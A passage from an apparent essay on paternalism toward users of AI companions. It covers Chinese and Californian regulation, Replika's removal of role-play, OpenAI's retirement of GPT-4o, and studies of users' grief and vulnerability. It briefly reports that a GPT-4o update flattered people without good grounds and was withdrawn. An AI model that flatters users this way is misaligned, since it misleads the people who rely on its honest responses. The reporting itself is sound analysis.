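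Few people object to requiring companies to let users leave easily, since this preserves the users' choice. Limiting excessive use is harder because someone has to define "excessive". A widower who spends two hours a night with his AI companion may be using it too much, or about as much as his neighbour watches television. Medicine doesn't offer a threshold either. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on people whose AI companions changed or disappeared, finds that the evidence doesn't establish dependence on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

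A provider that is unsure where the limit lies may stay well short of it. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents before the rules took effect. A woman who talked to such an agent every evening would lose it even if nobody had judged her use excessive. The Italian order had a similar effect. The regulator was acting for Italy and was worried about minors, but AI companions also stopped expressing affection to adults in Ohio.

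The exemption for ordinary tools is also hard to apply, because much companionship seems to happen on general-purpose assistants, according to Elon University's survey of US adults. The woman in the reassurance case uses one, and her provider could reasonably think it runs a work tool unless it looks at the messages she sends late at night.

### California protects minors and informs everyone

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, on 13 October 2025. Built In reports that a series of teenage suicides had raised alarm about chatbots. For adults, the law mostly requires operators to provide information. They must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes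 Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to disclose that a chatbot is artificial even when they think their customers already know.

Operators must also publish a procedure for preventing content about suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for directing users to crisis helplines. Bass, Berry & Sims, another law firm, notes that they must send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. Those reports will include the number of crisis referrals, which will be hard to interpret because a high number could mean that many users are in trouble or that the software is very sensitive.

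If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A teenager could talk to a companion for two and a half hours every night without ever seeing a reminder, and it is doubtful that such reminders work at all.

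The California Legislature let people who suffer an actual injury from a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Suppose a teenager chats for six hours a day for 30 days, and the app never gives him the two reminders due each day. If a court counted each of the 60 missed reminders as a separate violation, the minimum would be $60,000, but he would first have to show that missing them had injured him.

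Elected representatives had a say in SB 243 because it went through the ordinary legislative process. Its author has already proposed extending it with a 2026 bill, SB 300, which would change what an operator must know about a user's age before the duties apply and widen the rule against sexual content for minors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the California Behavioral Health Association among the new bill's supporters and the industry group TechNet among its opponents.

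### The cost of depending on a company

A company can make its users uneasy without changing anything, because they know it could. For *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott (2026) read 1,131 posts from a Replika forum and surveyed 610 US adults who had used companion apps. People who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable and perceived a greater imbalance of power, and those who felt more vulnerable tended to have lower well-being.

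The Brazilian newspaper Tribuna do Paraná reports that users feared developers would alter their companion's personality or close the service. They also felt more vulnerable when a companion seemed to need them or expressed sadness about their absence. A company can't promise to stay in business forever, but it can remove the displays of need without taking away anything users value.

Warmth and availability, by contrast, were associated with higher well-being and less vulnerability, so the same relationship can comfort people and leave them exposed. These findings rest on people's perceptions at one time, and an anxious person may both notice the company's power more and feel worse for unrelated reasons. Still, the power itself is plausibly a burden, just as a tenant has reason to worry if her landlord can evict her tomorrow, even if he is kind and never does.

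Abboud and colleagues recommend that companies consult users before changing an app, help them cope when a relationship ends, and remind them that companions don't feel real emotions. The last recommendation is doubtful for the reasons Laestadius and Campos-Castillo gave, since attached users mostly know this already.

### Most of the harm did not come from paternalism

Judged by the reasons that companies and governments gave, only some of these decisions meet Dworkin's definition of paternalism.

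| Decision | Main reason given | Paternalistic towards adults? |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removes role-play | A regulator's concern about minors | Hardly: adults lost it as a side effect |
| OpenAI withdraws the flattering update | The model flattered people without good grounds | No: the company corrected its own product |
| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o, August 2025 | A newer and better model | Mostly not |
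| OpenAI routes sensitive conversations | Better answers for people in distress | Yes, usually of the soft kind |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, 2026 | Few users, and work on newer models | No |
| China limits excessive use | Dependence and psychological harm | Yes, and hard paternalism if the user's choice is informed |
| California requires disclosure | People may be misled | No: it informs them |
| California requires break reminders | Protecting minors | Not applicable: it covers only known minors |

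Companies and governments often have mixed reasons for deciding for users. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and the public interest among the aims of the Chinese rules, along with people's legitimate rights. Replika was protecting itself from a large fine as well as protecting children. If OpenAI made GPT-5 colder partly to discourage unhealthy attachment, the August change was partly paternalistic, even though the company presented the model as progress.

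Replika's removal of role-play and OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o, the two decisions known to have upset many people, were mostly not meant for those people's good. The user who complained of a tyrant parent was probably wrong about OpenAI's motive, because a parent acts on a view of what is good for the child, while OpenAI was mainly changing its product. The grief on Reddit therefore can't count as evidence against steering people for their own good, since hardly anyone was trying to do that. It does show that a designer can hurt people badly by changing a companion, and a designer with better motives could hurt them just as much.

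These decisions gave third parties little protection. They protected minors the most, since minors were the reason for Italy's order and for most of SB 243. The Chinese provisions on harm to real relationships could in principle help a neglected spouse or child, though they place the duty on the provider.

### Would notice, choice or gradual change have helped?

Negative posts rose by 25 points on the forum for Replika, which gave no warning, and by 13 on the forums for ChatGPT, whose GPT-5 launch OpenAI had advertised. This difference shouldn't be attributed to the warning, because Replika sells intimacy while ChatGPT is mostly a tool, so ChatGPT users had less to lose. Advertising a new model also doesn't warn people that the old one will disappear, and one of the posts Lai quotes complains of losing GPT-4o "without prior notice".

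Advance notice seems to have let some people part from their companion more gently. Scientific American reports that when the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, users had a few days' notice, enough time to say goodbye. One user, whom the magazine calls Mike, still felt he was losing the love of his life.

Evidence about choice is better because it comes from an experiment. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some imagined that the companion turned cold and rejected them, and others that nothing changed. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original version. The table gives average mourning on a scale from 0 to 100.

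| | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |

When the companion turned cold, the option to go back reduced mourning by 12 points to 39, still far above either figure for an unchanged companion. Apparently, a change people could undo still felt like a change. When the companion hadn't changed, the option increased mourning slightly, perhaps because users wondered why anyone would offer a way back unless something had happened. These are reactions to an imagined update, and reactions to a real one could be stronger or weaker.

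The possibility of undoing a change can also keep people from moving on. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), which draws on posts from AI companion communities, finds that users who think a change is reversible get stuck trying to fix it. Many of them believe their companion still exists and that the company has locked it away or censored it, according to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary on OpenAI's forum. People who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure.

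These findings are consistent if what matters is whether users can actually get the old version back. A button that restores it the next day ends the uncertainty, whereas someone who hears a rumour that the right prompt will bring back the old personality may spend months of evenings trying. By this reasoning, OpenAI helped subscribers when it restored GPT-4o, but it would have helped them more by saying in August how long the model would stay. Users had seen one protest succeed, so they had good reason to expect that another would.

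None of the companies tried a slow change, so the cases don't show whether it would hurt less. The forum summary describes "sunset modes", in which a companion winds down gradually before it ends. That could be kind if the user knows about it. A companion that became a little more distant every week without explanation would leave her wondering what she had done wrong, and an anti-paternalist rules out that kind of weaning. Even improvements can hurt users. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, with 302 users, a companion that merely understood language better raised mourning from 14 to 21, and one that could now also love hundreds of other users raised it to 40.

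De Freitas recommends that companies minimise updates that change a model's warmth. This is sensible when the model's manner is harmless, but following it strictly would be a mistake because companies could not correct flaws that users love. GPT-4o's admirers, for example, loved a model that OpenAI had found too flattering. Testing a companion over months before release would catch more such flaws.

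### How the cases bear on the four positions

Anti-paternalists can find support in Replika's removal of role-play for adults who had paid for it. Mill expected outsiders to interfere in the wrong place, and this interference affected users on continents it wasn't aimed at. But a right to make one's own choices doesn't include a right to a particular product forever. OpenAI didn't force anyone to do anything when it retired GPT-4o. Anti-paternalists who think it still wronged people need a further basis for that claim, such as the duty of care that Manzini and colleagues describe or a promise the company had made.

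Supporters of training for long-term well-being could object that all the measurements stop too early. One would expect thirty days of misery after any close relationship ends, including a bad one, and many people are glad a year later that they left. The studies of Replika and ChatGPT followed forums rather than individuals, so they don't show whether anyone was better off months later. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the benefit is unknown. A company that wanted to rely on that benefit would have to contact the same users after a year, including those who had moved to another app. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) lists model updates among the outside forces that shape these relationships, and some of the users it studied responded by rewriting their instructions or moving their companion to another platform.

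The changed Replika is an awkward example for defenders of friction. A companion that says "let's change the subject" is less accommodating than before, and it can refuse, which Marigold's Nate never did. But users learned very little from it. They hadn't asked for resistance and couldn't negotiate with it, and those who blamed the developers didn't even see it as coming from their companion. The case clearly illustrates Cai and colleagues' condition that people should agree to antagonism beforehand.

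Whether users reflectively endorse a change again depends on when they are asked. In February 2023 many Replika users would have rejected the change, and the company reversed it for them in response. But they judged it while missing their companions. Users who had never restored the feature might have approved a year later because they had thought it over, or only because they had got used to its absence. OpenAI's 0.1% figure is ambiguous in the same way, because nearly everyone who had once preferred GPT-4o may have come to like its successors better, or many may have given up.

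Suppose OpenAI became convinced that nightly reassurance does harm and wanted ChatGPT to stop giving it. If the company made the change without warning, the woman in the reassurance case could ask her usual question one evening and get a brisk refusal, much as Replika's users did. The company could instead tell her a month ahead what will change and why, let her try the new behavior early, and keep the old behavior as a setting, with an end date if the setting is temporary. She might choose to keep the old behavior. If the company still wanted to remove it, it would have to weigh the harm done by the reassurance against how removing it would affect people.
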